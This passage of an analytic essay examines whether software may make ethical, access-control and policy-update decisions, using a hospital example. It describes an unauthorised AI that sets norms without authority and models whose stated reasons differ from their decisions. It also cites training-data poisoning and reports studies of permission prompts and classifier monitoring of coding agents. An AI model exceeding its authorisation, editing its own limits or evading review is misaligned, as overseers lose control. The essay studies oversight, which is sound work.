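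Speed is a stronger argument in the nurse's case. If the hospital requires a manager to approve every exception, the patient may have to wait while someone finds a manager at three in the morning. Leaving the judgement to a person doesn't remove software from the decision, since the lock has already blocked the nurse. The hospital is choosing between software that immediately denies access and software that immediately opens the record and reports the nurse's access.

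The case for delegation also supports keeping the hospital's software in use, even though no one authorised it to make ethical judgements. If the hospital switched it off and went back to its old procedures, some patients would get worse decisions, and anyone who wants the software removed has to accept that.

### When consistency breaks down

A model's consistency depends partly on how people present a case to it. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models argued the cases as advocates, and models in 20 configurations acted as judge. If advocacy made no difference, each advocate would have won about half the time. The stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending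 on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, again depending on the judge.

Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge who never responds to a good argument is a bad judge, so being swayed by advocacy is not necessarily a fault. Advocacy sways human judges too. But when the researchers reversed the order of the two sides in the trials between the strongest and weakest advocates, between 11% and 58% of the results changed, depending on the judge, even though the order of the arguments should not affect the decision. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would have to test the one it meant to use.

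An access system with the same weakness would favour well-written requests. A nurse in a hurry might type "unconscious, need allergies", while a colleague wanting to read about an ex-partner could spend the evening writing a convincing request, perhaps with help from another language model. Scottish Legal News' *Study* reports a similar worry about courts, where AI judges could favour parties with better lawyers or better AI tools.

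*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that models are not yet fit for judges to use in interpreting contracts and statutes. In security, there is the further problem that attackers may corrupt the model. A speaker at a panel reported on by Harvard Law School cited Google research in which someone could plant a false fact in a model by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains that feed its training data. If many hospitals relied on the same model, one planted fact could affect them all.

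### Persuasive advice and right advice

People often rate models' ethical advice highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations above those written by people. A later study, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* by Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and saw no significant difference in nuance.

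Experts seem about as likely as other people to prefer AI advice, although the evidence is thin. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, ran a similar comparison with GPT-4. Their raters included 17 academics and clergy with experience of ethical decisions. Across all groups, people who had to choose preferred the model's advice 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

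These ratings measure how the advice strikes readers, who had only the text. To judge whether it is right, they would also need the facts of the case, the effects on everyone involved and some standard for judging them. A fluent and sympathetic answer can recommend the wrong thing. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes much of the models' advantage in such ratings to their style of writing. Meincke and colleagues found that 53.2% of people preferred the human expert's advice when they knew the source of each piece, but only 46.3% preferred the same advice when they didn't.

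When software judges other software, the layout of an answer can affect the verdict. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports an experiment by researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University, in which GPT-4o had to choose the better of two answers. When the researchers recast answers as comprehensive lists, the model reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases. An organisation that uses one model to check another's ethical decisions may therefore get verdicts based on layout rather than ethical merit.

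Ratings are stronger evidence when the raters can spot errors. A contract law professor will probably notice a misstated rule, but the dilemmas in The Ethicist have no agreed answers to check against. Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, describes a study in which 16 professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then graded answers without knowing their source. They preferred the models' answers in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, though the better of two answers can still be wrong.

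If the access system refused the nurse politely and with good arguments, strangers might rate the refusal highly even though her patient was still in danger. The panel in the other example would sometimes make wise decisions that most people disliked. A system trained to earn good ratings would learn to avoid such decisions, so high ratings couldn't show that it judged as the panel would.

### Acting for the right reasons

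Suppose that software did reach the right decisions. Purves and colleagues argue that something would still be missing. They wrote about autonomous weapons, but their argument can be stated for any decision that seriously affects a person:

1. Someone who makes such a decision should act for the right reasons, as well as do the right thing.
2. To act for a reason, one needs an attitude such as a belief or a desire.
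3. Software has no such attitudes.
4. There is therefore a moral objection to letting software make the decision, even if it decides correctly.

Purves and colleagues compare the machine to a soldier who fires only at legitimate targets but does so out of racial hatred. Most people would not want an army to send him, even if he shot exactly the people a good soldier would have shot. Purves and colleagues accept that the objection could be outweighed if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

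Many philosophers would reject the opening premise because they separate the rightness of an act from the merit of the person who does it. If the system opens the record and the nurse finds a penicillin allergy, the patient benefits whatever the system's motives were. Purves and colleagues could reply that we do care about motives in official work, and would object to a police officer who stopped only people he had grounds to stop but did it because he enjoyed humiliating them. But his motives are worrying partly because they predict how he'll behave when nobody is watching. Software without motives doesn't raise that particular worry, though it may fail in other ways.

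The claims about attitudes can also be disputed. Some philosophers hold that a belief is whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour, in which case a machine might have one. Experiments can't easily settle this. Haas and colleagues, whom Zhu and Lazar cite, argue that current tests show at most moral performance, not the deeper competence that would justify trusting a model.

Some evidence suggests that the reasons models give are not always the ones that drive their decisions. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, cites two papers which found that models' stated moral positions can differ from what they decide. Posner makes a similar point about AI judges, but he thinks human judges' published reasons also differ from their real ones. An inaccurate explanation matters to the nurse whether or not software has beliefs, because if the system tells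 her it refused because of her ward, and the real cause was the hour or the wording of her request, she can't correct the mistake.

Oddly, Purves and colleagues' objection would apply to a model at her hospital that weighed the patient's needs, but not to the crude ward rule. Few people would keep the crude rule for that reason, since it could kill someone. Purves and colleagues consider a similar problem with landmines. An ordinary mine doesn't choose whom to kill, so their objection applies only to a smarter mine that does, even if it spares civilians. They accept this and say that the lives saved must be weighed against the objection.

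The objection does not seem to explain what is wrong with the unauthorised judge, which decides as the panel would but may care about nobody. Suppose the software were replaced by a group of equally wise people who sincerely cared about patients and met in secret to decide who may read which records. They would be acting for the right reasons, but the hospital would still be entitled to stop them because they would lack authority.

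### Standing to choose a norm

The last argument concerns standing, meaning a recognised right to make a decision on other people's behalf:

1. When reasonable people disagree about a norm, whoever chooses one for all of them exercises authority over them.
2. Such authority comes from election, appointment, law or consent. Good reasoning alone doesn't confer it.
3. Software has no authority from any of these sources.
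4. Software therefore shouldn't choose norms, however well it reasons.

People can agree on every fact and still dispute many security choices, such as where to set a face-match threshold, so it matters who makes them. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, describes an experiment in which AI models took different sides of such a dispute. He and a colleague collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether a party should break a contract to take a better deal if it can fully compensate the other side. Lawyers have argued for more than a century about whether that is wrong. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

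All the models correctly identified when a breach would be profitable, so their disagreement was probably about values. Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software, and he recommends checking important advice across several models. His numbers still support the view that a firm choosing a model may also be choosing a position in that disagreement over values.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority seriously challenges the claim that good reasoning doesn't confer authority. He argued that an authority is normally legitimate when people act on their own reasons better by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. On that view, the unauthorised judge might earn authority just by being wise. But Raz added the condition that, for the kind of matter in question, deciding correctly must be more important than deciding for oneself. Decisions about drug allergies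 easily meet this condition. It is less clear whether decisions about how much privacy patients should give up for faster treatment meet it, because patients may reasonably want a say even if they would choose badly.

Two parties to a dispute can also give software authority through arbitration, in which they agree to accept a private decision-maker's ruling instead of going to court. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, advertise an AI arbitrator whose authority rests on such contracts and on the US Federal Arbitration Act. They say that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. They are selling the product, so their claims about its quality need outside testing, but a company that signs the contract has consented to the arrangement, unlike an unconscious patient. The companies also wrote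 the contract that the arbitrator applies, so they still choose their own norms and delegate only the task of applying them.

Patel and Weinbaum, in *When machines judge without knowing*, argue against delegating ethical judgement in cybersecurity. They write that language models produce "outputs, not accountable decisions" and don't reason about values. The experiments on moral reasoning make the second claim hard to defend. The point about accountability doesn't depend on how well a model reasons. It raises a separate problem that philosophers call the responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a machine's mistake. Posner has a similar concern about cases that could go either way, where he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

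The question of standing gives little reason to stop software from helping the nurse. If the hospital's policy owner has adopted an emergency override, the software opens the record under that person's authority. The owner could also let a model weigh the reasons in unforeseen cases, within limits and with a log of each decision. Even without an approved exception, most people would forgive software for opening the record once, as they would forgive a porter who broke a lock to reach a patient. They would be less forgiving if it then gave every nurse access to every record because it judged that policy better.

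Lack of standing explains the objection to the unauthorised judge better than the other arguments do. Patients don't know that the model sets the rules, so they can't argue with it or press the hospital to replace it. The example stipulates that the model is wise, but a hospital board that discovered it would see only an unknown program with control of the records, and would have to test it before trusting it. If the tests went well, the board could authorise the model to apply rules and weigh unusual cases, while keeping the power to withdraw it. The board could also ask the model to propose norms and adopt the ones it agreed with.

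The board would still have to watch for changes it didn't intend. Rizner's experiment suggests that replacing one model with another can change the norm the system applies, even when the written policy stays the same. A hospital might install a new version to save money and find that its records had become easier or harder to open, although nobody with authority had approved the change.

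## Whether software can update the policy it enforces

A hospital that replaces one language model with another may change its access policy by accident. It could also ask software to change the policy on purpose, for instance after Parliament gives employees a stronger right to flexible hours and the payroll rule of 07:00 to 20:00 no longer fits. Such an update has four steps:

1. detecting that a law or norm behind the rule has changed
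2. interpreting the change, which means working out whom it affects, from what date, and what the rule must now permit or refuse
3. drafting a new enforced rule and testing it
4. adopting the draft, so that the system starts to apply it.

Software can do much of the first three steps for written law, but it makes enough mistakes that a person has to check the results. It is weaker on social norms, which nobody publishes. However good the software's draft is, adoption still requires someone with the authority to put it into force.

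### Detecting a change in the law

Law changes through identifiable events, such as a new act or a court ruling, each with a date and usually a published text. Hart pointed out that a legal system includes rules about who may change the law and how, and rules about what counts as valid law. From this, de Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, concludes that software can't infer from news coverage or from how people use words that a law has lapsed, and has to find the event that ended it.

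Laws change often. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared 156,650 Thai court decisions with the law as it stood in September 2026 and found that 51% cite law that has since changed. Of the 1,031 acts that Thailand's parliament has passed since 2002, 55% amended or repealed earlier ones.

Ordinary software can easily compare two versions of a statute. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives the example of a schedule to Britain's Localism Act 2011, in which two consecutive versions, each about 105 kilobytes, differ in a single paragraph. A file comparison finds that paragraph at once. It also picks up changes of no legal importance. In 12 of the 259 pairs of versions in the same collection, only editorial notes differed. A file comparison can't determine whether the new paragraph affects anybody's access rules.

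It can be hard to get the current text of a law. An amending act usually gives only instructions, such as "replace 3,000 with 5,000", and somebody has to merge them into the statute. In Germany this can take more than a year, according to *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025). People also miss changes. In 2019 a German court banned evening matches at a new football stadium in Freiburg because of noise limits that the government had relaxed two years earlier.

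Prior and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, to merge 908 amendments into four German legal codes. It produced exactly the right text in 50.3% of cases. For chains of successive amendments, which averaged 2.8 amendments each, the figure fell to 20.5%, partly because a later amendment may alter words that an earlier one inserted. Errors in extracting text from the official PDFs also lowered the scores, especially for income tax law. Larger and newer models would probably do better.

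The model's texts scored 93% to 99% on automatic measures of similarity to the correct ones, but a single word can change a legal duty. A legal expert examined 100 of the inexact versions and judged that 48 changed the substance of the law. Most needed only a small correction, but someone had to notice the mistake first. A Japanese system from 2008 had reached 99.5% accuracy with sixteen text patterns because it worked from structured files. Governments could therefore prevent many of these errors by publishing amendments in a structured form.

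An organisation can also rely on a register that lists which documents have replaced which. Registers have gaps, but language models that check documents tend to follow them. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) gave four models answers that cited outdated internet standards. Each model received the title, date and summary of both the old standard and its replacement, and in some runs also a register entry that wrongly listed the old standard as in force.

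| Model | Outdated citations caught from the documents alone | Caught when the register wrongly listed the standard as in force |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

When warned that the register was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most of the problems they had started to miss. They also went back to raising false alarms about standards that newer ones had updated but not replaced. A policy owner who gives software a list of amendments should therefore include the same warning and expect to dismiss some alerts.

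### Norms that change without an event

Nobody enacts or repeals social norms, so no formal event marks a change in them. Software can count possible signs of a change, such as complaints or refused logins, but it can't easily determine what caused them. A rise in refused night logins at the hospital might show that payroll staff now work after dinner, or that somebody has stolen their passwords.

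Some language models are bad at identifying why court decisions changed, even when given a description of what changed. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) gave models that description with a summary of a Korean judgment, and asked whether the direct cause of the shift in the courts' decisions was a change in society's attitudes, the legal text, precedent or the facts. On the 28 questions about attitudes, GPT-5 answered 24% correctly, about the same as guessing, and Gemini 3 Flash 77%. On changes in the legal text, they scored 71% and about 90%. Both models ran at a low reasoning setting, so these are not their best results. But a hospital monitoring its own logs would have no description of the change to give them.

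The hospital might instead let a system learn its unwritten norms from past decisions. Suppose it trains a model on five years of requests to open files outside normal hours, each with the manager's answer. Training adjusts the model until its answers match the managers' as closely as possible. If managers refused most night requests because they thought office staff should work by day, the model will refuse most of them too. The records give few reasons for the decisions, so the model can't distinguish sound judgement from prejudice, or from a custom that has since died out.

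Retraining on newer decisions helps only if people have begun to decide differently. Once the model makes the decisions, its refusals become the next training data, and it can keep enforcing the old norm after every manager has dropped it. Legal language models have a similar limit. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) reviews methods for keeping such models up to date and notes that these methods take effect only after a new statute or interpretation appears in the training data.

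Learning can also make a rule too lax. If nurses often look up their neighbours' records and nobody objects, a model trained on the access logs will treat this as normal, although nobody with authority has permitted it. Common practice is some evidence of what people accept, but a practice may be common only because nobody is punished for it.

Training written principles into a model does not help much either. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) point out in *Executable Governance for AI* that each policy change then requires new data and new training, and that there is no straightforward way to check that the model complies with each duty.

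### Which version of the law applies

Whoever finds an amendment must then work out which events it governs, because an old law, like an old police policy, can still govern events from its own time. Language models wrongly apply superseded rules when an amendment came after their training data ended, and they wrongly apply new rules to events that happened before those rules took effect.

In one test question from Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, a German police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is on duty. The order was unlawful, but an amendment that August would have allowed it. A model that relies on the current text will wrongly clear the officer. On 113 questions that required an older version of the law, three models from 2025, answering from memory, reached the right outcome 35% to 50% of the time. These scores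 are poor because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer.

The preference for new law is stronger in real Chinese cases. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but courts still apply those statutes to many earlier events. For *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024, half under the old statutes and half under the new code. They gave nine models the facts and claims from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied. The score was the number of provisions that both the model and the court named, in the same version, divided by the number that either named. Every model scored above 0.70 on cases under the new code and below 0.25 on cases under the old statutes.

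The models had the legal knowledge they needed. They correctly identified which statute a passage came from at least 88% of the time, and correctly answered more than 80% of abstract questions about when each law applies. A short reminder to consider the timing of events and whether the new law was retroactive helped most of them. On the old-law cases, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from about 0.14 to about 0.49 and that of GPT-5.4 at its high setting from 0.24 to 0.42, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 0.02 to 0.11. More reasoning effort without the reminder rarely helped, so an organisation can't assume that a stronger model will check dates unprompted.

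Using the wrong version of a law does not always change the answer. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 models the correct section of Thai law, sometimes as it stood on the day of the decision and sometimes as it stands now. The current text lowered the average score by only 0.25 points out of 10. The score fell by 0.45 points where the amendment had changed the rule, and did not fall where it had changed only the wording. Where parliament had repealed the section, leaving the models no current text to cite, the score fell by 0.79 points.

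Even with an average loss that small, the outcome for one person can be completely reversed. In one Thai case, a woman claimed her dead sister's old-age payment from the social security fund. The court refused her because the version of the law in force at the time did not list siblings among the heirs. A later amendment added them, and a model given the current text awarded her the money. Checking only the section number would not have caught the error, because the number stayed the same.

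### An amendment with a transition period

Amendments often keep the old rule in force for some people for a while, and the provision that does so may be outside the main text. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) studies an example from South Korea, where small or medium enterprise (SME) status brings tax, finance and procurement benefits. An April 2014 amendment introduced new size limits from 1 January 2015, but a supplementary article let firms that were SMEs under the old rules keep that status until 31 March 2018.

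Suppose that a procurement website admits only SMEs to certain tenders. A firm that qualified under the old rules but is too large for the new ones tries to log in on three dates:

| Date of login | What the main text implies | What the website should do |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | The government has published the new limits, but they are not yet in force | Admit the firm under the old rules |
| March 2017 | The firm is too large | Admit it, because the supplementary article preserves its status |
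| May 2018 | The firm is too large | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear. The law normally lets a firm that outgrows the limits keep SME status for three more years. The supplementary article excludes firms with preserved status from this grace period, but it doesn't specify whether the exclusion ends when the preserved status does. The firm may therefore get its three years from April 2018 or never get them.

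Bae found no official answer and turned to the annual reports of listed companies, in which each company states whether it is an SME. The two readings gave different results for 189 reports, and 130 of these matched the stricter one. This shows what most companies did, which is not necessarily what the law required.

An engineer could write either reading into the website's rule in a few lines. The choice determines which firms may bid, so the software should refer it to the policy owner rather than pick the reading it rates as more likely. Even a program that ignores the problem after 2018 must still include the transition. When Bae added the transition to a hand-written program, agreement with the companies' reports for 2015 to 2017 rose from 83–86% to 89–90%.

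### How far retrieval solves the problem

Engineers answer much of this evidence by arguing that a model does not need to remember the law, because software can retrieve the current text and supply it with each question. When the text changes, the model's answers change without retraining.

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair tested the reply by comparing models working from memory, models with web search, and models given German provisions in force on the date in the question. The table shows how often each reached the right outcome.

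| Model and type of question | Memory | Web search | Law in force on the relevant date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, law amended after training | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, law amended after training | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, older law applies | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law applies | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, older law applies | 37% | 40% | 50% |

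The reply is largely right about superseded law, as long as someone maintains a collection of legal texts marked with their dates. Web search is a poor substitute, especially for older events. Even when the models had the right provisions, their reasoning was fully correct in only about half of their answers about recent amendments, so they may have reached some of the right outcomes by luck.

Retrieving only current texts can also produce wrong answers about earlier years. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) describes a question about French corporate tax for 2018, when the standard rate was 33⅓%. A system that held only today's statute retrieved the right article but answered 25%, the rate since 2022. Such errors are hard to spot because the citation is genuine. The same model answered correctly once the system retrieved the 2018 version.

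Selecting a version by date requires knowing which date matters. In the German tests, the software took the date from the question. Huang and colleagues object that real disputes often involve several dates, such as when two companies signed a contract and when one of them broke it, and that choosing the decisive one is a legal judgement. The choice is easier for security systems, because every login and face match has a time stamp and most decisions concern the present.

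Supplying the right text also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it properly. In *BLT* (2023), an early study, Claude 2.1 returned the old wording of a statute in 17 of 1,000 trials even though the prompt contained the amended version. Models have improved a great deal since, but they still don't always use the law they are given well. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 33 models in late 2026 with a search tool and the applicable Thai law. The best scored 7.78 out of 10 on a marking scheme for bar examinations, and six did worse with the tool than without it.

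Retrieval therefore removes most of the risk that a system will apply a repealed statute to current decisions. It can't settle a disputed transition clause like the Korean one or retrieve a social norm that nobody has written down.

### Turning a sentence into code

Suppose that the hospital's policy owner now wants payroll staff to have longer hours, and writes: "Payroll staff may open personnel files for their work between 06:00 and 22:00." Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, describe a tool that uses a language model to turn such sentences into policy-as-code. The tool first checks that the sentence states an access policy, then extracts its parts:

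- decision: allow
- subject: payroll staff
- action: open
- resource: personnel files
- condition: between 06:00 and 22:00
- purpose: for their work.

It compares these parts with a list of the roles, actions and resources that the organisation recognises, and stops if a crucial one is missing. It then writes a rule in Rego, the language of a widely used program called Open Policy Agent. For the hospital's sentence, the rule might read:

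```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.role == "payroll"
    input.action == "open"
    input.record == "personnel"
    input.hour >= 6
    input.hour < 22
}
```

The first line refuses every request that no other rule permits. The rest allows a request that meets all five conditions. Purpose is no longer a condition because a login request doesn't include the clerk's reason for wanting the file, so the rule will allow a clerk to open her manager's file at noon out of curiosity.

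The tool then checks the code for errors, compiles it and generates tests. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy ran it on 485 access statements. It accepted 389 of them as clear policies, and 371 of those (95.3%) compiled. Each compiled policy was tested with one request it should allow and one it should refuse. The policies correctly allowed 82.2% of the first kind and correctly refused 98.9% of the second. Of the 485 original statements, 63% became a policy that correctly allowed its test request.

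The negative tests are easy to pass, since a rule that refused everybody would pass all of them. The positive tests are more informative, but Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failures to badly generated tests, particularly for complex policies. This is plausible, because the pass rate on the same policies fell to 62.1% when they used a simpler method to generate the tests. But if the tests can be wrong, a failed test doesn't show whether the fault is in the rule or the test. Their generator had trouble with conditions about time, which the hospital's rule depends on.

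A more serious weakness is that the tests come from the same extracted parts as the code. If the model misreads 22:00 as 20:00, it may write a rule that closes the files at 20:00 and a test that checks for the same closing time. The test would then pass even though the clerk can't log in at 21:00. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recognise the risk and propose having a separate model or a person write the tests. Neither would help if the original sentence poorly expressed what the hospital wanted.

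Code can also give right answers for the wrong reason. In an early run of Bae's experiments, a language model wrote a program for Korean SME status without seeing the supplementary article. The program still preserved the older firms' status until 2018, but it did so by applying the three-year grace period instead of that article. Tests with dates before April 2018 would not have revealed the difference. Bae recommends checking such programs against records of real decisions, because a test based on the same interpretation of the law as the program can overstate how well the program works. The hospital could rerun last month's login requests through the new rule and ask the payroll office about every request whose outcome changes.

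Some policies don't translate into testable rules. Datla and colleagues built a similar pipeline that extracts rules from whole documents, and had a language model judge which rules could be checked objectively. It classed about 86% of the rules from the US health privacy regulations as checkable, but only a third of those from the EU AI Act's articles on high-risk systems. The pipeline can run again whenever a document changes, and it can flag rules that contradict each other. But it found only 76% of the relevant passages that human readers had marked in the health regulations and 55% of those in the EU Act, so an organisation that relied on it alone would miss many duties.

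### Microsoft's trial of an access policy agent

Administrators spend much of their time maintaining existing rules. Microsoft sells an AI agent for this work in Entra, its login management system. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, tested the agent for Microsoft on 162 administrators hired through a freelance marketplace. They randomly chose 79 to receive the agent's suggestions, and the other 83 worked without them. Both groups could use other AI tools.

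| Task | Average score without the agent (0 to 1) | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find two overlapping policies to merge | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Find which recommended policies are missing | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Plan the gradual introduction of a new policy | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Add new users to the right policies | 0.49 | 0.76 |

Total scores were 48% higher with the agent, and administrators needed 43% less time to reach the same accuracy. Microsoft has an interest in this result, but random assignment makes it fairly credible that the agent caused the improvement. But the trial used a simulated small organisation, and Bono and colleagues did not measure whether administrators relied on the agent too much. An administrator who copied every suggestion would have scored well whenever the agent was right.

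The agent helped most with finding missing policies, but the score of 0.46 was still low. The administrators had a complete list of recommended policies to compare with the organisation's own, so nobody had to notice that a law had changed or work out what it required. The trial therefore shows that software can help people keep rules in line with a known standard, but it offers little evidence about what happens when the standard changes.

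Microsoft lets customers limit the agent to making suggestions or allow it to create new policies in report-only mode, which records what a policy would have done without blocking anyone. In either case, an administrator decides whether the policy takes effect.

### Adopting the new rule

Even if software found the change in the law, interpreted it correctly and wrote a rule that passed every sensible test, the hospital's old policy would still be in force. A bill that a clerk has drafted perfectly is not law until Parliament passes it. Hart's point about rules of change applies on a smaller scale to a hospital, whose board determines who may alter its policies. The earlier argument about standing also applies, since good reasoning alone doesn't give software the authority to choose a norm for other people.

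A change in the law seldom determines exactly how access rules should change. If clerks gained a stronger right to flexible hours, the hospital would still have to choose whether to open personnel files until 22:00, all night, or all night with an alert to a supervisor. The law would probably permit all three, so reading it accurately wouldn't be enough to choose one. Longer hours suit the clerks, but they also give anyone who steals a password more time to use it, which increases the risk to the staff whose files are stored there.

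If a person must approve every change and a new statute takes effect while the policy owner is on holiday, the system will go on enforcing a rule that has become unlawful. A hospital also gains little by waiting for a signature on updates that involve hardly any choice, such as replacing one statutory figure with another or adding a new payroll clerk to the payroll group.

The policy owner can authorise such updates in advance. The authorisation might let software copy a new figure from a named statute on the day it takes effect, provided that the software notifies the owner and can restore the old figure. The software then acts under the owner's authority, much as it does when it applies a rule. The authorisation still has to be narrow, because an automatic change can spread a mistake to every computer at once. Organisations often release changes in stages for the same reason.

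The software should not be able to alter the authorisation. If it could add new kinds of update to the list, it might start by updating statutory figures and eventually decide how much privacy the hospital's staff should have.

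## Human review of individual decisions

Once a policy owner authorises a rule, the software applies it to every event, and some results will be wrong. The usual safeguard is for a person to check the system's alerts before anyone acts on them. How well this works depends partly on the number of alerts.

### The workload

Suppose that a hospital's network produces a million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The analysts' day then looks like this:

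- real alerts: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- false alerts: 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000
- share of alerts that are real: 99 ÷ 1,099 ≈ 9%
- time needed at five minutes per alert: 1,099 × 5 minutes ≈ 92 hours.

The detector is very accurate, but harmless events outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one. Its small error rate therefore produces ten false alerts for each real one. Checking every alert would take more than eleven people working eight-hour shifts. A team of three would have 79 seconds for each alert.

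The hospital could make the detector stricter. If it flagged only 0.01% of harmless events and caught 90% of malicious ones, the analysts would receive about 190 alerts, nearly half of them real, and need 16 hours to review them. The detector would miss ten attacks a day instead of one, but the analysts might miss fewer. Suppose the team of three, with 79 seconds per alert, dismisses one real attack in five. About 20 attacks get past the analysts and one gets past the detector. With the stricter setting, they have more than seven minutes per alert and might dismiss only one real attack in twenty, so the total falls from about 21 missed attacks to about 15. These error rates are invented, but the hospital can't find the best setting from the detector's accuracy alone, because the setting also affects how well its analysts work.

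### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when most alerts turn out to be false. In the hospital's security operations centre, 91% of alerts are false, so analysts learn to expect a false alarm. The volume of incidents and the shortage of skilled staff, which Malatji gave as reasons for automating this work, also leave analysts little time to check each alert carefully.

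Some of the most detailed recent measurements come from programmers, who face a similar task when an AI agent asks permission to run a command on their computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of such requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. Most requests are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the prompts don't protect users who disable them, and security analysts who mute a noisy detection rule may be doing much the same thing.

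Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can affect even reviewers who have plenty of time. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

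EDPS also cites Durham police, who used a program called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but often followed the rating. This is weaker evidence than the mammogram experiment, where the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong, because the officers may have agreed with ratings that were right.

Alert fatigue and automation bias can lead to opposite mistakes. A tired analyst dismisses a real attack because most alerts are false, while a guard stops the wrong shopper because the face-matching software is usually right.

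### Anthropic's test of human and automated review

Anthropic also ran a controlled study of how well people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The researchers also gave the same commands to a classifier, a program that labels each command as allowed or blocked.

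The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, and subtraction gives the rest:

| | Person blocked the command | Person approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row matters most to an organisation that wants people to catch what the classifier misses. Of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, the testers stopped only six. Adding their review would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. People might do much better if they saw only a few doubtful commands and had time to study each one, but the study did not test this.

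The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop might also come from differences between testers, if those who clicked through prompts fastest saw the most prompts.

The testers were paid to complete tasks in a practice environment and had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have read commands less carefully than a developer whose company's customer database is at risk. The study also covered only one kind of decision, a quick yes or no to a line of code, so its numbers don't carry over to an analyst who can search the logs or an officer comparing two faces. Anthropic sells the product that includes the classifier, and it published the study while announcing that the classifier would become the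 default.

More seriously, Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the study. A program that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones, but it would have been useless. At Gusto, a company that uses the classifier, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, but it is unclear how many of those blocks were mistakes.

Records of real use are consistent with the study. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the gap.

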